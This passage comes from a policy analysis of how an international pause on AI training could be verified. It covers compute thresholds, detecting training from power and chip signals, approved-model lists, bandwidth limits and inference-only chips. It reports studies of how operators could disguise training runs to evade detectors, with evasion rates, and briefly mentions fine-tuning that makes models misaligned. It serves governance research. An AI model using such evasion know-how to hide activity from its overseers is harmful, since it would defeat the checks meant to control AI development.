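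Heim and Koessler nonetheless recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage, and that a regulator would have to keep remeasuring a model because many companies fine-tune it many times. The EU's law, by contrast, suggests that the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Neither way of counting helps much with a strong model that already exists. Adding 1% to the total will rarely put a model over a threshold, and someone who downloads its weights can start from all the compute its developer used.

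MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training partly solves this problem because it would stop large changes to models that anyone can download, but not small ones. The 25-minute fine-tuning run estimated in the previous section would need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute at which a run must be reported.

A cap on training also misses capability gained afterwards, since developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so if a dangerous model existed, the verifier would have to watch far smaller clusters.

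As algorithms improve, more dangerous runs fit below the limit and are missed. In the previous section's example, 90% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones exceeded the limit, which gave a likelihood ratio of 9. If efficiency gains let half of the dangerous runs fit below the limit, the ratio falls to 5. With 1% of all runs dangerous, the chance that a run below the limit is dangerous rises from 0.11% to 0.56%. Most small runs would still be harmless, but small size would be weaker evidence of safety.

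### Training spread over many small sites

The formula gives the compute for one run, but the chips used in that run can be in different places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training spreads the work across several clusters, while decentralised training uses chips contributed by a community. Both have become more practical as researchers have found ways to train with less communication between chips. Kryś and colleagues warn that such runs would be harder to detect and to shut down.

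The treaty forbids joining small clusters for a single run, but MIRI acknowledged in April 2026 that this ban might be hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes building a simulator from published experiments to predict how well such runs would work at sizes nobody has tried. The danger was that an operator could secretly spread thousands of chips across sites each too small to register. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

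MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster must now be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total (the amount in 16 H100s), even if their computing power is below the old limit. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the operator to use five times as many sites. The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Every extra site adds people who might report the operation and equipment that inspectors might find.

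MIRI's April post says that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" and, together with inspections and whistleblowers, makes secrecy highly unlikely. MIRI's full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), is more guarded. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, Rahman found that an operator could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any cluster large enough to trigger monitoring. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than $4 billion of hardware, a cost that MIRI calls unappealing but not prohibitive.

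A memory limit seems to make cheating more expensive, but not too expensive for a state. The chance of catching a state that cheated would then depend mostly on chip tracking and informants. The cost figures come from a simulation of runs larger than any in the published experiments, so they could be too high or too low.

### The case for a crude rule

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that size measures danger well. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it would prefer thresholds based on capability and treats compute as a substitute until these mature. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls compute thresholds "one of the best options available" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler agree that estimating risk or testing capability would be more accurate, but point out that both are much harder than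 measuring compute. The case for compute thresholds is therefore that a rough rule may prevent more harm than an exact one if verifiers can check only the rough one.

A size limit can catch more dangerous training runs than a rule against dangerous capabilities if violations of the size limit are easier to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that a size limit covers 70% of dangerous runs and the verifier detects 90% of the runs that break it. The verifier then catches 63% of dangerous runs. A rule against dangerous capabilities covers all dangerous runs by definition, but if the verifier can detect only 40% of violations, it catches only 40% of those runs. The size limit keeps this advantage only while it covers enough of the dangerous runs. If better algorithms cut its coverage to 40%, the verifier catches 36% of dangerous runs, fewer than under the capability rule.

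The defence also depends on what happens to a run that exceeds the limit. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to act as a first filter, after which regulators examine the model itself. The developer of a harmless model caught by such a filter only has to do some paperwork. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too far removed from risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead, and MIRI's ban would use compute to make that decision. Experts who responded to the 98 statements in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on what role compute thresholds should play.

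MIRI argues that a ban cannot wait for a better measure. Its staff would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, and a test afterwards may come too late. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett says that proving to another state that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. If he is right, a rule that stops dangerous models from being trained is better than one that accurately identifies them afterwards, even if the first rule also stops many harmless models.

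Arms-control treaties offer some precedent for limits on size. Scher and colleagues mention that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and that a 1974 treaty capped those tests at 150 kilotons. But unlike the destructive power of a kiloton, the capability that a fixed amount of training compute can produce grows each year. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts up to thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. To track algorithmic progress and judge when the ban had become too loose, inspectors would depend on testing the medium-sized models that the treaty still allows.

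## Telling training from inference by physical signals

A verifier enforcing MIRI's draft treaty would have to tell permitted inference from banned training in the same registered data centres. Physical signals may help, because the chips in a large training run have to stop and coordinate at every step, while chips serving customers do not.

### Why large training runs have a rhythm

In a large run, developers divide each batch of examples among thousands of chips, which then repeat a cycle:

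1. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the batch. It multiplies matrices almost without a break and draws close to its maximum power.
2. Chips that finish early wait for the slowest one.
3. The chips send one another their gradients and average them. They do little calculation while the data is moving, so their power draw falls.
4. The chips update the weights and begin the next batch.

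*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, takes its figures for this cycle from published measurements. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Calculation fills 55% to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the rest. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper drops, towards the 20–25% of full power that idle chips use.

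Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts together, the building's draw swings by a megawatt. If they varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically vary by about 10 kilowatts, since independent variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips. A chip working alone has much smaller regular swings because it doesn't wait for others. On a single Nvidia A100, the three researchers measured a swing of a few watts, about 0.4% of the chip's power.

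Inference also proceeds in steps, but it lacks this rhythm because the serving software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. In the researchers' model, inference fluctuates more than training overall, but the fluctuation spreads across many frequencies.

Measurements from working data centres support this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud facilities in which the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

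Sources disagree about how fast the rhythm is. Mughees and colleagues put the communication between chips at 20 to 40 cycles per second, compared with one cycle per second in the study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham. Mughees and colleagues may be describing shorter exchanges within a training step. A verifier would have to determine the rate at real facilities, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to register a rhythm reliably, or at least 80 readings per second for a rhythm of 40 cycles per second.

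### Tracking the rhythm from a power meter

A verifier can look for a rhythm in a power recording by computing its spectrum, which shows how much of the variation happens at each frequency. A steady cycle produces a narrow peak. But overheated chips or congested network links can slow a real training run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours, which spreads the peak across a range of frequencies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a faint periodic signal as its frequency changes.

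The method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it compares 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second:

contrast = ln(strength of this frequency ÷ median strength of all 23).

An algorithm then chooses one frequency per frame, so as to get the highest possible value of

score = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

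The subtraction penalises jumps. A real rhythm drifts slowly, so a path that follows it collects high contrasts with few jumps, while a path through random noise has to jump often to do the same. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

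The test used simulated power draw from a data centre where one dominant job took 90% of the computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The dominant job was either training or inference, so the method had to detect a large training run among small ones, as it would under a treaty that allows small runs.

When the operator did not try to hide the runs, the tracking method detected all of them at low and moderate drift and 96% at the highest drift tested. A simpler test that looked for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 23% once the drift reached 0.4 cycles per second. A theoretical best test, given the exact statistics of both kinds of recording, detected every run, at most four percentage points more than the tracking method.

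The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had nearly the same effect (32%), because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

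### Runs that an operator tries to hide

The researchers then assumed an operator who knows the method, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tried eight disguises at 46 settings in total, and the method still detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. Two versions of one disguise did much better than the rest:

| | Cheaper version | Costlier version |
|---|---|---|
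| Five-minute recordings missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute to reach the same training result | 93% | 267% |

The verifier eventually catches most runs because weak evidence accumulates. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings. If a disguised run triggers the detector in 10% of them and inference triggers it in 1%, the verifier can expect about 29 detections a day from the run and three from inference.

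For each recording, a formal version of this test calculates p, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high. It then converts p to 1 ÷ (2√p), so a recording with p = 0.01 contributes 5 and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7. The test multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the recordings are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a given facility is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

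More time would not catch every run, however. Of the 26 runs in 200 that went undetected for a day under the cheaper version, 25 left no evidence that grew over time, so this test would probably miss them after a month as well. The disguise would still slow these runs, because at 93% extra compute, a run that normally takes 30 days takes 58 on the same chips. Better settings lowered the extra compute to 81%.

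These costs come from training a very small language model, with 30 million weights, and may be different for a large one. The detection rates are also less certain than they look, because none of the recordings came from a real data centre. The researchers based the training half of their simulation on published measurements, but they devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces. If real inference is more regular than theirs, the false-alarm rate will be higher. Equipment that smooths a building's power draw to help the grid could also weaken the rhythm, and the verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

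### Other work with the same rhythm

Even a perfect meter would detect a periodic schedule rather than training itself. The researchers simulated five loads that train nothing, including an ordinary program with a cycle like that of training, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three classifiers that perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference all labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

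Some of these loads occur in practice. The A100 that the researchers measured had a slow oscillation, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, caused by its power management. Companies also run inference in large regular batches, for instance to evaluate a model on thousands of questions. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the building to compile the list, and an operator who knew what was on it could exploit it.

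One of the five loads performed every calculation of a training run and then discarded the update. Its weights never changed, so it was not training in the sense used here, but its power draw matched that of an ordinary training run. Power readings therefore reflect the computation around an update and give no direct evidence that any weights changed. This hardly matters to a verifier looking for cheats, since few operators would pay for a training run and throw away the result.

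### Measuring closer to the chips

A probe on a chip's power cable picks up detail that a building's meter averages out. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current's magnetic field 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and non-AI work, using 17 open language models, and trained a classifier to tell the three apart. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

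The clearest sign of training was a drop in a chip's power draw while it updated its weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. Inference has no weight update. The signal at the building's meter comes mainly from chips waiting for one another, but this drop can also reveal training on a single chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during an update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one.

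Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters Nvidia's chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, instead of a probe. They read nine of these counters once a second and collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier reached 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. When they left one type of chip out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

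Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. The classifier averaged 95.2% against disguises it had not seen, or 92.2% counting those designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. Those were the hardest to catch, with detection between 43% and 87%. Runs on several chips were much easier to catch (at least 99.6%) because the traffic between the chips revealed them. The tests used at most eight chips, but the result is encouraging for a verifier who mainly cares about large runs.

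The operator's software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents this, but such hardware does not yet exist. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for signs of use that don't require trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, such as how fast a chip multiplies matrices and reads from memory when given a set task. These signs indicate how busy a chip is, but a verifier needs to know more than that.

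The figures from these studies are not directly comparable. An accuracy of 98% combines missed training with false alarms, and it depends on the mix of workloads in the test. The 96% for facility power is a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Study | Where it measures | What it tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | The building's power supply | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 27% of recordings detected, 87% of runs within a day |
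| Gargiulo and Kulp | The chip's power cable | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy over all the work tested | 43–87% detected |

Detectors may also fail on kinds of permitted work that their designers left out. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and applied them to his own recordings from an H200. The classifier trained to resist disguises labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

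Prompt reading could plausibly be mistaken for training because both keep a chip's calculating units busy. Rahman and Tajdari found that 35% of the non-training set-ups in one of their tests had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range of training. A detector that relied on this ratio alone would raise many false alarms, so they also use patterns over time.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

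In Kimpson's own method, the operator first declares what work a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's electrical current during that work. A detector trained only on these recordings then flags anything unlike them, so nobody has to define what training looks like. In this test, the declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training under five disguises. When Kimpson ran it continuously for a day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But he tested only one chip and one small model, did not adapt the disguises to the detector, and did not include the disguise that had caused the most trouble in earlier studies.

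The detector's accuracy depends on the recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. With recordings from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same text-generation work on other days. The verifier would notice these false alarms, but if some training gets into the recordings, the detector may later accept training without raising an alarm. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording. Kimpson also recommends running known training from time to time to check that the detector reacts, and choosing examples that resemble the declared work, since a faulty detector can still react to obvious ones.

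An alarm from this method means the chip did something other than the declared work. Ordinary non-AI programs set it off 99.8% of the time. The method can therefore help catch false declarations, if the operator can list everything the chip will do. A cloud company whose customers run whatever they like could not easily produce such a list.

### Reinforcement learning

Each of these methods relies on a difference between training and inference. But reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model has to generate outputs before the chips can update the weights.

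By the earlier formulas, generating a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N weights, and training on it takes another 6N. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the run trains on every token it generates. But it can take far more than a quarter of the time, because the model generates tokens one at a time and the speed of the chip's memory limits the pace. If chips perform operations a tenth as fast during generation as during training, generation takes 20 ÷ (20 + 6), or 77%, of the run's time.

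For most of that time, a power meter would record a pattern close to that of ordinary inference for customers. The training rhythm would appear only in bursts, and the tracking method averages its score over five minutes, so a reinforcement-learning run might score lower than pre-training even if nobody tried to disguise it. Nobody has measured how much lower, and none of the detection studies above reports a test on reinforcement learning.

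Kimpson's recordings provide some indirect evidence. His detector caught 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, within longer periods of inference. Short bursts of updates may therefore be easy to detect with a probe on each chip and good recordings of the permitted work. It is less clear whether a meter on the whole building could detect them.

A developer may also use separate groups of chips to generate outputs and to update the model. The generating chips never change any weights, so a detector that classified their work as inference would be correct, even though the work is part of a training run. An agreement that permits only inference would have to specify whether this work counts as inference. A verifier might then need to know where the outputs go, and a network tap could be more useful for that than a power meter.

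### How much training, and what kind

Rahman and Tajdari argue that operators cannot avoid using energy on the backward pass. But the verifier does not know how many tokens the chips processed, so total energy use may not distinguish training from inference. A chip that trains on a million tokens may use about as much energy as one that runs inference on three million. A verifier who does detect training still has to find out how large the run is.

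Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden calculation a perfect power meter could overlook. They start from

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead.

The meter measures only the total on the left. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 80 to 120 megawatt-hours. A reading of 115 could come from the job alone, or from a version of the job that uses 80 megawatt-hours plus 35 megawatt-hours of something else.

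Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 chips that the hidden work could, in the worst case, equal 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in less precise formats. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The strictest additional checks, which include repeating the declared work, lower the worst case to 5.9%.

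A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If the 5.9% figure also holds for H100s, the hidden share could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The rhythm is therefore more useful than the energy total for enforcing such a limit, because it can reveal a large run even when the total looks normal.

Observers can learn much less from these signals about what a run is for. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their counters reveal nothing about the training data or the weights, since companies would otherwise object to the monitoring. Finer measurements can reveal more, which gives operators a reason to refuse very sensitive probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's design, and even its weights, from physical emissions.

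Physical signals can therefore help show whether training is taking place, and a rule that allows only inference in a given building could be enforced largely by monitoring them. But they cannot show whether the training is safe. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the runs on secure and insecure code each updated the model 43 times. A probe on the chips might detect every update, but it would count 43 in both runs.

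## Permitting only what can be checked

A verifier doesn't have to recognise every dangerous run if the rule lists what operators may do and forbids everything else. The parties would agree on an approved list of programs and models, and the verifier would only check whether the chips are running something on it. To check a model, the verifier would compare a fingerprint of its weights with the approved fingerprints. Training changes the fingerprint whatever the data contain, so the secure-code and insecure-code versions of a model would both fail the check.

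According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, totals such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training reveal little about whether a state is complying, which is a reason to prefer such detailed rules. But an approved list also forbids harmless work that nobody has approved yet. How much it forbids depends on how the parties enforce it. They could inspect the traffic of each data centre, slow the connections that training needs, or replace today's chips with ones of little use for training.

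### Plan A and its approved list

The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed the first of these approaches in July 2026. Semafor describes its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, as a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. The group set out its ideas as a story about the years to 2040, but its announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

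*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how stable such a deal would be, summarises the timetable. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

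Kokotajlo argues in an interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that states could check all this. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and later equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

At a site declared for inference, the check would work roughly as follows:

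1. The parties agree on the inference code and the model weights that the site may use.
2. Taps on the network cables record everything that enters and leaves each rack, or cabinet of chips.
3. The verifier picks a random sample of these records, and a separate server that the verifier trusts runs the approved program on the recorded inputs.
4. If the server's outputs match the recorded ones, the approved model could have produced that traffic. A mismatch means that the rack sent out something else.

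MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, in which computers with no outside connection do the comparison. Its list can cover scaffolds as well as models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, so approving the two together gives a better indication of what the model will be able to do.

A self-described non-expert who reviewed the plan's verification proposals in the summer of 2026 asked how replaying traffic could distinguish training from inference. The verifier would see the program on the server, but someone might have written it to be confusing. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, also rules out a perfect method for classifying every possible program this way. One of the plan's authors replied that the verifier only has to find the program on the list, not classify it.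 This seems right, but somebody must still read the program before it goes on the list. The advantage is that approvers can refuse any code they don't understand, whereas a verifier who finds strange code on a running chip has to work out what it does.

The reviewer also worried that training might be slower, because operators need software that gives the same result every time to make the outputs match exactly. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from such software and the American company Thinking Machines reports 5%. The author had no answer to the worry that a verifier's server would expose trade secrets and customers' conversations, and agreed that it should count as an open question.

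Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the problem of secrets by letting an operator prove that an approved program produced an output without showing anyone the weights. In the reviewer's tests on tiny models, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. But if the verifier demands a proof for only one token in a billion, the extra work comes to about 0.1% of the total (10⁶ ÷ 10⁹). The author had heard from specialists that each proof must cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which could multiply the extra work by another 10,000, but the reviewer disputed this.

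Most of the equipment does not exist yet. Amodo Design, a hardware firm building prototypes for the plan, divided the engineering into 17 workstreams. According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test version of the network tap, the firm rated only four as active.

Under Plan A, a company could keep serving approved models to customers, but it would need permission to change them. If a bank wanted to fine-tune an approved model to answer questions about mortgages, it would have to do so in an audited cluster and then apply for approval of the result, because the new weights would not be on the list. A company that found a faster way to run its model would also have to wait for approval, since the list covers the code.

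Safety researchers would face the same procedure, because many of their experiments involve training. Researchers studying emergent misalignment trained a dozen models several times each, and made some of them bad on purpose. Plan A would allow such work in audited clusters, where companies would have to publish their research. Kokotajlo has a strong reason to keep this work going, because he doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone to make superintelligent AI safe.

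Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests how the list could grow. It gives examples of claims that an operator might prove, including that training follows agreed code and data, and that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. A developer could prove the first claim while training a new model, then submit the model for testing. If the model passed, other sites could run it and prove the second claim.

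### Limits on the connections between chips

A physical limit can make large training runs impractical without anyone reading code. Article VII of a companion draft to the treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an international agency restrict the bandwidth between chips (how much data they can exchange per second) and the latency (how long the data takes to arrive). The stated purpose is to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. The agency could also cap how fast chips calculate or use their memory, and restrict number formats to tell AI from other work.

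Bandwidth limits burden training more than inference because training chips have to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, a full gradient is a terabyte. An answer to a customer is text, at a few bytes per token. Plan A also includes bandwidth limits, and its reviewer suggested 10 megabytes per second for each rack, on a rough estimate that a rack serving text needs only a few. At that rate, sending one gradient takes

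10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. If the calculation in each step takes ten seconds, the limit makes the step about 10,000 times longer.

Plan A would also remove the separate network that links racks for training. The reviewer doubted that this would achieve much by itself, because the ordinary network that carries prompts and answers might be only four times slower. The limit works only if both networks are slow.

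The slowdown would be much smaller for training methods that need less communication. Extrapolating from a published run with 72 billion weights, the reviewer estimated that such methods might reduce the slowdown to about tenfold for a trillion-weight model. This estimate is untested, and the true figure could be much higher, because the published run trained only 20 copies of the model in parallel and a leading data centre would need thousands.

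Whether tenfold is enough depends on how many chips escape monitoring. Let u be the share of the world's AI chips that nobody monitors, and s the slowdown on the rest. If cheats took over every monitored chip as well as the hidden ones, their training capacity, as a share of what all the chips could do without limits, would be

u + (1 − u) ÷ s.

| Slowdown on monitored chips | Capacity left if 1% of chips are unmonitored | Capacity left if 0.1% are unmonitored |
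|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 100-fold | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.1% | 0.2% |

If 1% of chips are unmonitored, slowing the monitored chips by more than about 100-fold achieves little, because at that point the unmonitored ones already provide half of the remaining capacity. The AI Futures Project thinks the unmonitored share might be as low as 0.1%, at the optimistic end of its range, which would make a 1,000-fold slowdown worth aiming for.

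To strengthen the limit, Plan A would have operators periodically erase the racks' memory and reload only approved weights. Changes to a model build up over many training steps, so frequent erasure would keep each rack's model close to the one it started from. But in Amodo Design's first test, a complete wipe with proof took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes that the method could not reach. The plan's author proposed keeping storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

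Some harmless work needs fast connections. Generating video produces far more data than generating text, and according to the plan's author, AI agents that watch a screen, or later control robots, also need a lot of incoming data. A generous allowance for incoming video is risky because new weights could be sent over the same connection. Weather simulation and other scientific computing also rely on chips that constantly exchange data.

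The limit would hinder some safety research that involves no training. To study how a model reaches its answers, researchers record its internal calculations. If each of 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the record is 2 megabytes per token, and a limit of 10 megabytes per second would let out the records for five tokens a second. Researchers could analyse the numbers inside the rack instead, if the operator's approved software allowed it.

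However, the limit barely slows small training runs, because chips inside a rack can still communicate freely. The 25-minute fine-tuning run described earlier fits on one chip and would be no slower. The limit therefore allows much safety research, but also any small run that makes a model dangerous. A bandwidth limit alone works like a limit on the size of training runs. The verifier still needs an approved list to keep unapproved small models off the chips.

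Article VII doesn't define a set of approved models, so extending permission would mean relaxing the limits at particular sites. The draft lets the agency treat data centres differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A weather centre might keep its fast network on these grounds, if inspectors were satisfied that it was forecasting the weather.

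Under Article VII, if the agency judges that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. The other designs also need a rule for doubtful cases, but this one puts the whole burden on the operator. If inspectors could give sufficient assurance for only 80% of chips, the operator would have to power off the remaining 20%, even if all of them had been serving customers.

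The default gives operators a strong reason to help build better instruments and to accept intrusive ones. It also makes the quality of verification affect money and power between states, because the country with more chips has more to lose from a strict standard. An agency under pressure might accept weak evidence as "sufficient", a term the draft leaves to the agency's judgement.

### Chips that can only run finished models

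In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus (2026). Under the proposal, the United States and China would stop training new frontier models for about ten years, and factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train such models.

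According to Holliday, the new chips would specialise in the operations that inference needs and restrict certain operations that training requires. The obvious candidates for restriction are the backward pass and the weight update, since inference needs only the forward pass. Holliday claims that even a large number of these chips would be of no practical use for training a successor to today's models, though they need not make training impossible.

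One type of inference-only chip has a single model built into it. AI Central's *Hardwired* (2026) describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Canadian company Taalas, which holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The factory etches the weights into the chip, so no later calculation can change them. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published an independent test.

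Even this chip isn't completely fixed. It has some rewritable memory, part of which can hold low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Where a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (16.8 million), an adapter of rank 16 adds two thin grids of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers in total. The chip adds their effect to the output of the fixed layer:

output = W × input + B × (A × input),

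where W stands for the etched weights and A and B for the adapter. The adapter is less than 1% of the size of the layer, but it is a form of fine-tuning, and small amounts of fine-tuning were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto an approved chip. An agreement would therefore have to put adapters on the approved list too, or require chips that don't accept them.

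A less rigid chip could load different models but have too little calculating power for training. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text takes little arithmetic and a lot of memory. While an ordinary AI chip generates text, its arithmetic units run at less than 10% of their capacity. If a designer removed nine-tenths of these units, text generation might hardly slow down, but a training run would need about ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. The chip would also process long prompts more slowly, because that work uses the arithmetic units more heavily. Such chips could in principle also block unapproved models, an option Holliday mentions.

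The plan relies on a supply chain with very few companies. Three of the paper's authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) that only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German company. A handful of governments could therefore control what kind of chip the world produces.

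Existing chips are harder to deal with. States would first have to find and register most of them, which Fithian thinks is feasible because such expensive equipment leaves a trail of sales and tax records. Until replacements arrive, inspectors would check that the old chips are not being used for training. The old chips would go out of use as production of inference-only chips grows. The English version of the article, in Mint, concedes that a pause might not last unless the census of chips is complete enough.

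A calculation shows how complete it would have to be. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. An evader with 1,000 hidden chips would need a hundred times as long, or about 42 years if the original run took five months. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after 4.2 years the hidden chips could match Astra with a five-month run. Surpassing Astra would take longer. The article acknowledges that the length of a workable pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

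The hardwired pause copes better than Plan A with growth in compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that compute keeps growing during a pause that everyone obeys, so a country that secretly resumes training can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. If a country's compute doubled every year from 2035 to 2040, a run that took 32 months at the start would take one month at the end. Kokotajlo proposes that states agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, but the destruction would have to happen when they trust each other least. Under the hardwired pause, new chips would add little to anyone's training capacity.

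This approach would block much more safe work. Once the old chips are gone, nobody can train even a harmless medical model, and safety researchers can't run experiments that change weights. The proposal includes "scientific preserves", sites under international control where training-capable chips would remain available for declared and transparent research. Safety research could continue there, but only as much as the preserves had room for and their managers approved.

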